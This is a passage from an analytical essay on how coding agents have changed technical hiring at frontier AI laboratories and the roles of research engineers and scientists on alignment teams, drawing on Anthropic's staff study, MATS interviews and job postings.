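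Agents have arguably changed independent researchers' work the most. One person can now run experiments that used to need a small team, at a few dollars each if the models are small. But that person's progress is still limited by having to choose the question, read the outputs and look for mistakes without a colleague nearby to ask, for example, why all the lies in the data are about cars. An hour with a sceptical colleague might ease that limit in a way that more agents don't, and it costs less than the chips.

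## How frontier laboratories' technical hiring has changed

If engineering skill had lost value, the companies that use coding agents most should be recruiting fewer engineers, or choosing them for different reasons. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, which the company published in October 2026, has data on both. Wilmers and colleagues argue that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers because it has organised its work so thoroughly around AI. They found that juniors made up a shrinking share of its technical hires and that its managers increasingly stressed autonomy and judgment. But a company can hire fewer juniors without wanting fewer engineers, so the shrinking share doesn't by itself show that judgment now matters more than engineering.

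### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The researchers interviewed 17 employees and used employment records, AI usage logs, output figures for several occupations, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messages and interview scorecards. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, dates the figures on junior staff from March 2025 to June 2026. Anthropic released charts and totals but no raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

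Over that period, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of hires in Anthropic's technical departments, and from 21% to 14% of staff. By the end, only 6% of technical job postings were for juniors. In other departments, the junior share hardly changed, and stood at 26% of hires and 25% of staff.

The two-thirds fall was in juniors' share of technical hiring, though Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, describes it as a fall in junior technical hiring itself. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), Anthropic had tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring was still growing in absolute terms. If technical hiring also tripled, Anthropic was hiring as many juniors as before, but the study's published shares don't show whether it did.

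A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's junior technical staff grew in number even as their share fell. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company has more than 3,500 employees. Technical staff have gone from 61% to 56% of the total. Suppose the company had a third as many people when juniors were 21% of technical staff. It would then have employed about 150 junior technical staff and 560 more senior ones, and would now employ about 275 and 1,690. The number of juniors would have nearly doubled while the number of more senior staff tripled. On these figures, juniors account for only 10% of the increase in technical staff, which is low for a period when their share of hires started at 27%. Promotions therefore probably explain some of the fall in the junior share, since someone who joined as a junior in early 2025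 may have been promoted by now.

The timing suggests that AI contributed to the decline in junior hiring. Postings dropped sharply from December 2025, shortly after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and in January managers in core technical departments began to discuss a declining need for juniors. The teams that used Claude most had found they could leave more of the coding and debugging to it. One employee said that it greatly helped performance engineers, who make code run faster, and that it "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". By April, engineering and research teams were giving less priority to hiring at the lower grades. In a survey that month, most managers reported that AI had led them to hire for different skills. Some had also cut back on hiring because of AI, including roughly one in three of those who managed machine-learning teams and one in five of those who managed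 software teams.

Managers had some reason to think that agents could take over this work. By summer, engineers were committing code about five times as often as in December. Since the company was growing fast over the same months, Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. They treated the first month with at least five agent sessions as the moment of adoption, and fitted an equation of this form:

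output of one engineer in one month = that engineer's usual level + that month's general level + *b* × adoption + noise

Adoption is 0 before the engineer starts using agents and 1 afterwards, so *b* estimates the gain from agents after controlling for how productive each engineer usually is and for busy months across the company. The estimated gain was large, but it may be somewhat inflated because adoption wasn't random, and an engineer might start using agents just when a code-heavy project begins.

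The researchers then compared agent-written code with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. They measured how much of each kind engineers deleted within 90 days or explicitly reverted, and looked for signs of haste, such as notes to fix something later. Engineers deleted and reverted no more of the agents' code than of the handwritten code. That is reassuring about routine quality, but the lie-detector team's code would also have passed these checks, because nothing in it needed reverting.

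### Six agent hours for every human hour

Anthropic's finding that agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August depends on how it counted those hours. It included only sessions that an employee started and directed, added together the hours of subagents working in parallel, excluded waits longer than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. In research teams, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours was 19 to 1. OpenAI's figure for its research organisation in the same month was 3.1 to 1, but the two companies may count parallel agents differently, so these ratios alone don't establish that Anthropic's researchers delegate six times as much.

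Agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to answer. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, so people can sensibly start more agents than they can attend to, and some agents would wait even if people had plenty of attention to give.

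The volume of text is harder to dismiss. To read everything that their agents wrote in a week, people in engineering and research would each need 424 hours. The figure comes from converting output to words at 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces) and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Working backwards, each person's agents produce about 6.4 million words a week:

424 hours × 60 minutes × 250 words = 6.36 million words

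Someone who read for ten hours a week would see 2.4% of it. A lot of it is presumably code, logs and false starts, so nobody needs to read it all, but the reader has to decide which 2.4% to look at. For comparison, reading everything would take 12 hours in marketing and 43 in finance.

Agents give little help with that decision. An engineer complained that they make trivial and serious requests with equal urgency. Telling the two apart requires knowing the system. A warning about a missing file may be trivial in one experiment, while in another it may mean that half the test questions never loaded.

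Employees have responded by spending more of their time managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. It includes writing specifications for runs with several agents, setting one agent to review another, and building dashboards to monitor them. In an automatic classification of 2,000 one-line session summaries, the share labeled meta-work rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. Short and long sessions count equally, so these shares don't show how many hours people spend managing agents.

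Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. Hochstein compares meta-work to management, and a fifth of the answers to an open question in the April survey described a move from doing the work to managing Claudes. But managers of people rarely have to build their own monitoring tools. Much of this new work calls for engineering skill, even if Claude writes the code, because somebody has to design, debug and maintain the monitoring pipelines and multi-agent specifications.

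### What interviewers write down

The most direct evidence about judgment comes from interviewers' scorecards. Another classifier counted which qualities interviewers mentioned in the scorecards of several thousand people hired since 2024. For technical posts, comments on autonomy and judgment grew the most, while domain expertise took up a smaller share of the assessment. Mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical candidates and from 7% to 28% for non-technical candidates, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. One hiring manager expected models to remain good at some things and bad at others, and so wanted people who could move between fields.

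Some of this change would have happened anyway as the company hired fewer juniors, because interviewers expect more autonomy and judgment from senior people. Suppose interviewers mention judgment in 30% of junior scorecards and 60% of senior ones (invented figures). When juniors fall from 27% to 9% of hires, the share of all scorecards mentioning judgment rises from 52% to 57%, even though no interviewer's standards have changed. Comparing scorecards within a single grade would remove this effect.

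The word "judgment" also covers engineering decisions, such as choosing a simple design over a clever one or refusing to launch a training run without a way to restart it, so an interviewer who praises a candidate's judgment may be praising engineering skill. The decline in domain expertise doesn't fit a simple shift towards research judgment either, since knowing a field well helps people choose good problems in it. Managers seem to be betting that Claude can supply much of the specialist knowledge as well as the code.

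### Returns on intuition

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", as The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now runs them. The headline goes too far, since 9% of Anthropic's technical hires were still junior, but Clark's reasoning matches the arithmetic of the coding speed-up. When everyone can write code faster, the absolute lead of researchers with better judgment grows.

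Clark's remark is about experience, though, which includes several things. Anyone with fifteen years in the field by 2026 spent most of them writing and debugging code without agents. If their intuition comes partly from that work, Anthropic is paying for the results of hands-on engineering, even if it no longer needs new recruits to do much of it. Long experience also gives employers a record to check, which matters more when a small exercise can no longer sort good candidates from bad.

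Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on Claude's website and on the desktop version of Claude Code, removed the coding interview from his own team's hiring in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports his view that watching candidates define a problem and reach a neat solution used to be a weak but real predictor of how they would do on his teams. Once Claude could do these exercises, he learned about as little from a small web-programming task as from a quiz on assembly language. He hasn't chosen a replacement, and meanwhile looks through portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking.

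This was one manager's choice. Applicants to other teams at Anthropic will probably still face a coding interview, and the company still tells them not to use Claude in live interviews or take-home tests unless it says otherwise.

Tristan Hume, who leads Anthropic's performance team, kept giving applicants a take-home test but redesigned it twice as Claude improved. Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants within the time limit, so Hume made the test harder, and then Opus 4.5 matched the strongest candidates. The third version uses unusual problems, in the style of puzzle games, that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve. The redesigns suggest that Hume still wants to know who is exceptionally good at making code fast, even though Claude is exceptionally good at it too. A test that Claude can pass may simply be a bad test, because it no longer separates applicants who understand the problem from those who can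 paste in an answer.

Rieseberg also disagrees with Clark about experience. He argues that new engineers can now outpace veterans because building things takes so little effort, and cites two fairly recent recruits who built a working graphical interface for Claude Code in a weekend. The first public version came out about eight days later. The example favors his argument because a prototype gets quick feedback and does little harm if it fails. Experience matters much more in a month-long training run. Clark and Rieseberg may each be right about the kind of work they have in mind. If so, Anthropic's falling junior share is a poor guide to which newcomers would do well there.

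### Seniority, growth or a shift to judgment

Three explanations of the fall in junior hires make different predictions:

| Explanation | Junior share of technical hires | Junior share of other hires | Senior engineers relative to senior research scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do the tasks juniors used to do | Falls | Steady, if agents do less there | Little change |
| Fast growth favours people who need little training | Falls | Falls | Little change |
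| Engineering loses value relative to research judgment | Falls | Steady | Falls |

Growth and money can't easily explain the whole pattern. Anthropic's sales, finance and recruiting teams had the same owners and funds as its technical teams and grew even faster, yet they kept hiring juniors at the old rate. Anthropic's revenue per employee in its fifth year was two to four times that of Google and Meta at the same age, so it can afford senior people in sales as well as in technical roles.

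The other two explanations differ only in the last column, and we can't tell which is right from Anthropic's division of staff into junior and senior, technical and non-technical. Job titles don't always help either, because some combine engineering and research. Anthropic's *Join our team*, an undated list of vacancies, includes posts for a "Research Engineer/Research Scientist" in audio and in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model.

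In the April survey of managers, a third of machine-learning managers were hiring less because of AI, compared with a fifth of software managers. This is weak evidence that engineering is not losing value relative to research judgment. If it were, software managers should have cut back more, because machine-learning teams are closer to research. Research teams also direct far more agent hours per person than the company as a whole, so managers seem to have cut hiring most where people delegated most. The evidence is weak because many people on machine-learning teams are engineers, and a manager who hires less may be cutting either engineering or research posts.

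Anthropic also has seventeen engineers for every product manager, the person who decides what a product should do, and Hochstein reports that the ratio is rising. If execution had become nearly worthless and deciding what to build had become much more valuable, one might expect the ratio to fall. Perhaps engineers now make more of those decisions themselves, which would fit the interviewers' interest in judgment and make it a quality they want in engineers. Even so, *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* (Сизов, 2026) reports that technical staff as a whole have become a smaller share of the company, partly because its business side is growing and partly because coding tools let other employees build their own software.

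Agents have made ordinary programming available to people who never trained for it, so engineers who offer nothing else face more competition than before. A salesperson who can build a small internal tool no longer has to ask an engineer for it. A design team that used to write short texts for Claude's website automated that work and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

Hiring has changed less than public statements about AI-written code would suggest. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, yet on the rough figures above, the company employs about 2.8 times as many technical staff as when it was a third of its current size. It still advertises for software engineers to make its computing more efficient, and for senior or staff engineers to plan its capacity. This shows that Anthropic needs engineers for work other than typing code, but growth alone could explain the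 hiring, so it doesn't prove that engineering skill has kept its value relative to research judgment. The company also has reasons to stress how much Claude does, since it sells Claude and was preparing to list its shares when it published the study.

### Other laboratories and the wider labour market

Evidence from other frontier laboratories is much thinner. Token Runner notes that every AI company promises more productive workers, but only one has published what happened internally. Wilmers and colleagues compare Anthropic with Google in 2003 and Meta in 2009, which doesn't show whom those companies hire now. OpenAI's account of its automated research intern covers how its researchers work, and a fall in requests for technical support doesn't show whether it recruits fewer engineers. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied to Rieseberg that she would rather watch interview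 candidates work with coding agents, because that tells her more about their coding skills. This is one engineer's preference, and such interviews would still test engineering skill.

Anthropic's figures may not describe hiring at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The most useful additional data would be each laboratory's technical hires by grade and type of work, along with their pay. Pay matters because a company might hire fewer research engineers when good ones become too expensive, and shares of hires alone wouldn't show this.

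Junior hiring appears to have fallen outside the laboratories too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on conversations with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Dominguez cites an August update from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, in which employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Dominguez also cites Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, who followed 62 million American workers and found that junior employment at companies adopting AI began to fall behind that at other companies in early 2023.

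Coding agents alone are unlikely to explain a decline that dates from early 2023, when no AI system could reliably build and run an experiment and Claude Code was two years away. Companies may have cut junior posts in anticipation of such agents, or the companies that adopted AI early may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic's own drop in junior postings, at the end of 2025, fits the arrival of capable agents much better.

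Hochstein points out that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because it can hire engineers trained elsewhere. Wilmers and colleagues list what Anthropic does for its existing staff, such as giving them shares, watching for jobs at risk and moving people to new roles, but concede that none of these measures directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. If fewer people become experienced engineers while laboratories still want them, experienced engineers' pay could rise for years, even if an hour of engineering added less to research than it used to.

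## Research engineers and research scientists in alignment teams

The people who run alignment teams described what they were short of in 2021, in 2024 and at the end of 2025, and their job descriptions list what they want from engineers and from scientists. This evidence is more direct than Anthropic's company-wide figures, which don't separate alignment teams from the rest and so can't show how the work of engineers and scientists on those teams has changed.

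### The shortage of engineers in 2021

Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, people working on AI safety could do little more than predict what might go wrong with future systems. Andy Jones (2021) argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that GPT-3 had given them something to experiment on. The experiments needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software, and few people in the field had learned to manage projects of that size. Anthropic, where Jones worked, also wanted more researchers, but Jones wrote that the shortage of great engineers was what held back its safety work. Anyone who could add a feature to a major machine-learning library in a few weeks was good enough to apply.

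Jones wanted engineers to do more than carry out other people's ideas. In the older arrangement, researchers wrote a rough prototype and handed it to engineers to clean up. Jones thought this picture of the job put off good engineers, who applied for research posts instead and did badly there. The picture was also out of date, because even the prototype now took serious engineering. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, and one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call each other.

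This was a recruitment post, though Jones had heard the same from several other safety organisations. Coding agents have since weakened the point about the amount of code. They have had less effect on the claim that an experiment on a large model is an engineering problem from the start, because that doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent writes the code.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

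MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, studied the same question more systematically three years later. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Carson Jones and colleagues, 2024) is based on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. MATS sorted people by how they work rather than by job title.

A Connector links theory to current experiments. Connectors can usually run experiments, but they choose them based on their own ideas about how advanced AI will behave. An Iterator is a strong experimenter who works in fast cycles, predicts how each run will turn out and knows what to run next as soon as compute is available. Neel Nanda is one of the examples. An Amplifier understands research well enough to do it but contributes more by managing people and projects. On the lie-detector team, a Connector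 might have asked whether lies told on request resemble strategic deception, while an Iterator would have had the matched test set running by the evening. An Amplifier might have noticed that no one had agreed to read the data.

| Who was hiring or funding in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier laboratories | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
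| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Frontier laboratories had a long backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. Many interviewees asked for roughly 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and had little need for another Connector. One interviewee complained about the many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

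Laboratories most wanted Iterators who could design a series of experiments themselves, which takes research judgment as well as engineering skill. In the discussion under the report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that it still undervalued research engineers. The team member said that the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which found millions of interpretable features inside a production Claude model, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. MATS replied that a research engineer is more or less an Iterator.

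Some of the advice from yams and colleagues on finding good Iterators is now out of date. They suggested comparing how many papers or GitHub commits people had produced, and preferring whoever finished a timed coding test sooner. Coding agents have made commits easy to produce, and finishing such a test quickly now shows little unless the candidate works without an agent.

Another reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Connectors often start new organisations, and employers don't list those roles as vacancies. The low demand for Connectors in 2024 therefore doesn't show that their judgment was worth little to the field. Amplifiers were also neglected. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more of them was the easiest gain in building up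 the field.

### What teams were short of at the end of 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. John Teichman, who carried out the interviews, calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Claude Opus 4.5 came out only in November, so the interviewees were mostly describing their experience with weaker agents than today's.

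Above all, organisations were short of senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Each senior person can mentor only a few people well, so organisations look for recruits who can work almost unsupervised, and they trust a known colleague's recommendation more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision.

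MATS Research lists research taste as perhaps the most essential missing skill, and the most elusive, but it also lists engineering skills. Organisations wanted people who could find their way around a large production codebase, learn existing infrastructure quickly, and judge how carefully to write code given how long it has to last.

The interviewees distinguished safety research at frontier companies from the work of putting safety methods into production. Researchers try out new ideas, and production engineers build the successful ones into systems that customers use. In those systems, a measure that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. If the lie detector had worked and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest answers, it would have made a good paper, but in a product that gives 10 million honest answers a day it would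 raise 100,000 false alarms. According to MATS Research, nobody can study this work outside a frontier laboratory, and it takes senior software engineering skill, usually built up over years in industry. Companies fill most of these posts with engineers they already employ.

Senior engineers also got more out of agents. They recognised badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it, while junior engineers often accepted it and somebody had to rewrite it later. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that experts rescue troubled Claude Code sessions far more often than novices do. This difference between senior and junior engineers also makes "engineering" too broad a category for a forecast. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, but the skills they wanted more of included architectural judgment and the ability to check what an agent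 has built.

Most of the technical organisations still mainly wanted Iterators, but they expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over daily experimental work. Their forecast deserves some caution, because the people interviewed in 2024 disagreed in their predictions and MATS has not formally checked how accurate the 2024 report proved. The 2024 report used "Connector" for someone who links theory with experiment, while the later study uses it for someone who creates an entirely new research paradigm, which very few people do.

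### What the job descriptions ask for

The clearest division between the two titles is in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 job posting from the British government's AI Security Institute for a team that studies whether people can still monitor and evaluate models reliably. Most other employers blur the distinction. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, takes applications for both titles through one posting, *Research Engineer/Scientist*, and decides afterwards which title suits the person. Anthropic also has a single posting for its alignment team, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Google still keeps separate formal titles, and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) describes the engineer's role.

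| Employer | Research engineers | Research scientists | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Production-quality code, and systems that speed up the whole team | Research taste, experimental design, finding flaws in safety claims | Directing AI agents and checking their work |
| Center for AI Safety | No separate list | No separate list | Several papers at top conferences or research at a leading laboratory; running and debugging experiments |
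| Anthropic | No separate list | No separate list | Significant engineering experience, some research experience, no formal credentials |
| Google DeepMind | Three years of software development, machine-learning engineering or research | Separate title, depending on background | Not specified |

All the scientist roles in this group involve coding. The Institute requires scientists to have written research code for machine-learning experiments. Every member of Anthropic's interpretability team writes code, runs experiments and interprets them, according to the company's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*. Engineers also do research. Google DeepMind's engineers are expected to investigate new alignment methods as well as build control systems for production.

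The Center for AI Safety goes furthest in giving research to engineers. Its job posting *Senior Research Engineer* (2026) offers them full ownership of projects "from premise to publication", with input from an adviser. *Senior Research Scientist* (2026), posted the same day, offers senior scientists "ambitious open problems". But the Center's Research Director chooses the research directions for both roles. Engineers and scientists there can therefore exercise a good deal of judgment about experiments but may have little say over which problem the organisation works on.

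FAR.AI, another safety non-profit, still keeps an engineering group alongside its research groups. Its *Head of Engineering (Research)* would spend 90% of their time on management and 10% on engineering as the technical staff grows from 15 to 30. Their coding can be rusty, but they must be able to read a research paper and see what is slowing the work down. The role fits the "Amplifier" type from the MATS interviews.

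Salaries don't suggest that these employers value research judgment more than engineering skill. The Institute uses the same salary bands for research engineers and research scientists, from £65,000 to £145,000, and the Center offers $140,000 to $200,000 for either role. Individual offers may still differ within those ranges.

Job descriptions also change slowly. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) still had the same text on June 30, 2026, and referred applicants to the system card for Claude 4, a model family from 2025. The absence of skill with agents from its listed qualifications is therefore very weak evidence about the team's daily work.

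### One role that directs agents

If agents write the code, engineers and scientists may both end up spending their days specifying work, checking it and deciding what to run next. Separate titles would then have little purpose.

Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, argues from public job descriptions that the research engineer and research scientist titles have already begun to converge. For example, a training run may be slow because hundreds of chips keep exchanging updates. A systems programmer could make each exchange faster, while someone with a machine-learning background could make the exchanges less frequent and adjust the training method to compensate. Choosing between these takes a person who understands both, whatever their title. Piskala attributes the convergence to the size of modern models. Jones described the same thing at Anthropic in 2021, long before agents could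 run an experiment, so agents may have sped up the convergence but didn't start it.

Google DeepMind offers the best before-and-after comparison. In 2025, its alignment team invited people to apply as either a research scientist or a research engineer, and planned to hire mainly engineers at first. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) describes the role as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. The company's risk assessment team expects everyone to be strong in both, according to *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*.

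Two people who share the title "member of technical staff" can still divide the work exactly as an engineer and a scientist did before. The AI Security Institute's requirement that both engineers and scientists direct agents is better evidence that the work itself has changed, but the Institute also kept a different list of skills for each role. Some merging of the roles still makes economic sense if engineering skill and research judgment are complements, because people with both then gain more from agents than a pair of specialists does.

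### Scientists who build alone

A scientist who used to wait for an engineer to build something can now have an AI agent build it. Africa's advice to stop funding implementation capacity and invest in people with good taste rests on something like this assumption, as does the expectation among MATS's interviewees that Connectors will become more valuable.

An invented project shows when it would happen. Suppose the project needs 10 days of judgment from a scientist and 30 days of building from an engineer. Either could do the whole project alone, but each takes twice as long over the other's part. If agents make building *a* times faster for both of them, the project takes:

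scientist alone = 10 + 60/a days

engineer alone = 20 + 30/a days

Without agents, the engineer finishes in 50 days and the scientist in 70. They take the same time when the speed-up, *a*, is 3. At a speed-up of 8, the scientist needs 17.5 days and the engineer 23.75.

Working together also becomes less worthwhile for the scientist. Before agents, the two specialists needed 40 days of work between them, 30 fewer than the scientist needed alone. With agents, they need 13.75 days, only 3.75 fewer than the scientist alone. If explaining the project to each other takes longer than that saving, the scientist might as well do it alone.

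Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post requires no background in software engineering. It is open to philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy experts, who will spend four months, from January to May 2027, on questions that have no single checkable answer. Applicants need a doctorate, completed or in progress, or equivalent research experience. They must also have used Claude and Claude Code in their daily work, because they will turn their expertise into evaluations and training environments for Claude. A philosopher might build hard cases in ethics, and an economist might write modelling problems with known answers.

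A few years earlier, most philosophers would have needed a programmer to do this. The fellowship suggests that Anthropic now expects them to use an AI agent instead, although fellows also get a concrete project, a mentor and the company's internal evaluation tools. Fellows will mostly improve how Claude reasons in their fields, AI safety is only one of the subjects, and the posts are temporary. The fellowship therefore shows that people can enter this kind of work without being engineers, but not that alignment teams prefer non-engineers.

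The arithmetic also assumes that a scientist who builds slowly still ends up with a correct experiment. In practice, a scientist who can't tell that an agent has misread the data may end up with a wrong one sooner. Scientists who already write research code are best placed to build alone, and employers were asking for them before.

### Engineers who run their own research

Agents could equally give engineers time for their own research. An engineer who used to spend a week implementing a colleague's idea could finish in two days and try one of their own, with the advantage of knowing when the agent's code is wrong. The Iterators of 2024 acquired much of their research taste by running many experiments, and an engineer with agents can run more of them.

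Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's alignment team, comes closest to making this case for engineers. According to the summary of his 2026 interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, there is more demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research, though conceptual ability and taste still matter. That is one team's demand, and it could exist more because the team needs people to put methods into Gemini than because it believes engineers will do better research.

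The Center for AI Safety's offer of whole projects to senior engineers is more direct evidence, but the Center selects heavily for engineers who have already shown that they can do research. Even for its ordinary engineering post, *Research Engineer*, it asks for at least one paper at a top conference or meaningful research at a leading laboratory. A good software engineer with no publications would have a better chance at Anthropic, which asks for much more engineering experience than research experience.

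In the hypothetical project, the engineer finishes first as long as agents speed up building less than threefold. At a speed-up of 1.5, the engineer takek 40 days and the scientist 50. But the model assumes that the engineer's judgment is slower than the scientist's but just as good. If the engineer picks a question that isn't worth answering, finishing sooner doesn't help. Running more experiments may not be enough, so an engineer who wants to benefit from agents has to spend some of the saved time choosing questions and getting criticism of them.

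### Differences by kind of work

In evaluations, research engineers and research scientists are already close to sharing a single role in which they direct agents. Agents can write most of a test, and the hard parts are deciding what it should measure and checking that it does. People from other fields can contribute here, as the Conceptual Reasoning fellows are meant to. According to MATS Research, expertise in evaluating language models is also one of the few things that can get someone from an outside fellowship into safety research at a frontier company.

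In interpretability, the need for engineers depends more on the size of the model. A scientist with an agent can fit a probe to a small open model in an afternoon. Studying a frontier model requires secure access to its internals, and the pace of many scientists' work can depend on the few engineers who build that access. In August 2026, Anthropic was recruiting an infrastructure engineer to build it for its interpretability team and help decide what the new effort should cover. Google DeepMind wanted its ideal candidate for applied interpretability to have machine-learning engineering experience, because it planned to use the methods in production.

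Theorists perhaps have the most to gain from agents but the fewest jobs in which to use them. An agent can turn a theoretical claim into a small experiment that the theorist could not have coded. But in 2024 yams and colleagues saw few openings for theoretical work that wasn't tied to current AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety still warns applicants with mainly theoretical backgrounds that they may not be a good fit. Showing a working experiment should make it easier for a theorist to persuade such an employer.

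Large training runs make engineering skill more valuable. The AI Security Institute considers it an advantage for its engineers to have trained or studied models of around 100 billion parameters, or worked on models too big to fit into memory. Scientists rarely have to keep such a run going, though they need to know what they can learn from it.

Production safeguards demand the most engineering. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* (2026) requires at least five years of software development and three of testing, maintaining or launching products. A doctorate or publications are only preferred, as is experience of using coding agents "with strong architectural judgment". Newcomers have trouble getting that experience because companies recruit for this work mainly from inside. Organisations interviewed by MATS Research suggested that training programmes should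 give fellows a shared computing cluster and a large model codebase, so they can practise on code that other people also have to use.
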